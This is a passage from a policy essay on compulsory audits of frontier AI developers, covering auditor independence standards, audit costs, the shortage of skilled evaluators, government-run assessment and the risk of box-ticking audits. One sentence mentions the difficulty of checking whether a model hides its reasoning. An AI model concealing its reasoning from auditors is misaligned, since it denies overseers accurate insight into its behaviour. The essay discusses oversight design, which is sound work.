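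The levels depend on auditors being honest, and the AI Evaluator Forum's standards address the conditions for honesty. AEF-1 sets a minimum for independence, access and openness about how the work was done, and evaluators complete a checklist that readers can inspect. The forum's open letter on embedded evaluators adds demands on the developer, such as promising not to retaliate in court. A legislator would need both kinds of standard, because an evaluator with no conflicts of interest may have seen almost nothing, and one with complete access may be hoping for a job at the company. The legislator would also have to close the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1's questions about conflicts of interest.

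### Cost, skills and box-ticking

Cost is a weak argument against compulsory audits of the largest developers, though it is the first objection opponents raise. METR's November study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Even at $500,000 a year per person, the labour would have cost less than $300,000. The main burdens on the developer are its own employees' time and the risk of leaks.

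Smaller companies have a better case. A $5 million audit would cost a developer at California's $500 million threshold 1% of its revenue, but would cost one a hundred times larger only 0.01%. Desai warned that an expensive process could shut small firms out, and suggested matching requirements to the risk. The revenue thresholds do this crudely, and they can miss a dangerous model trained by a small company, especially if the company starts from a model that a larger one has released. Regulators could also save everyone money by accepting one good audit in several places, so that a developer doesn't have to answer similar questions separately for Brussels and Illinois.

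The shortage of skilled evaluators is harder to solve. Six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December, but only a few organisations have tested the most advanced models in depth. If demand grows faster than the supply of skilled evaluators, the market will attract firms that can produce reports but can't test models. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor argued that rules for auditors would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Mandatory minimum standards would help with this, though they would worsen the shortage at first. Illinois has left 18 months between signing its law and the start of the audits, which at least gives evaluators some time to recruit.

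Governments could assess AI models themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal to build up a new industry of private assessors, and suggested that with only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The gain in speed is plausible, because one public team could learn every company's systems. But government assessors who were independent of developers would still depend on politicians, as the treatment of the American testing centre CAISI has shown. The same proposal would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but would let developers go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that the strength of such a rule depends on the agency's staffing. A government could therefore weaken it by cutting the agency's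 budget.

The objection about box-ticking has the most evidence. PwC approved Facebook's privacy programme by checking it against management's own description, and the platform audits were strongest on procedures. AI auditors will also be inclined to focus on procedures, since it is easier to confirm that a safety committee met than to check whether a model hides its reasoning. Legislators can counter this by requiring auditors to run their own tests, as the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 order did for Facebook.

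Accountants and technical testers are also beginning to combine their methods. Desai cites a joint scheme from the accountants' institute AICPA and the standards company AIUC, which pairs a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Repeating the tests is valuable because a developer may change an agent many times in a year. But the tests will become a formality if developers know them in advance, so assessors would need to keep some of them secret and replace them often.
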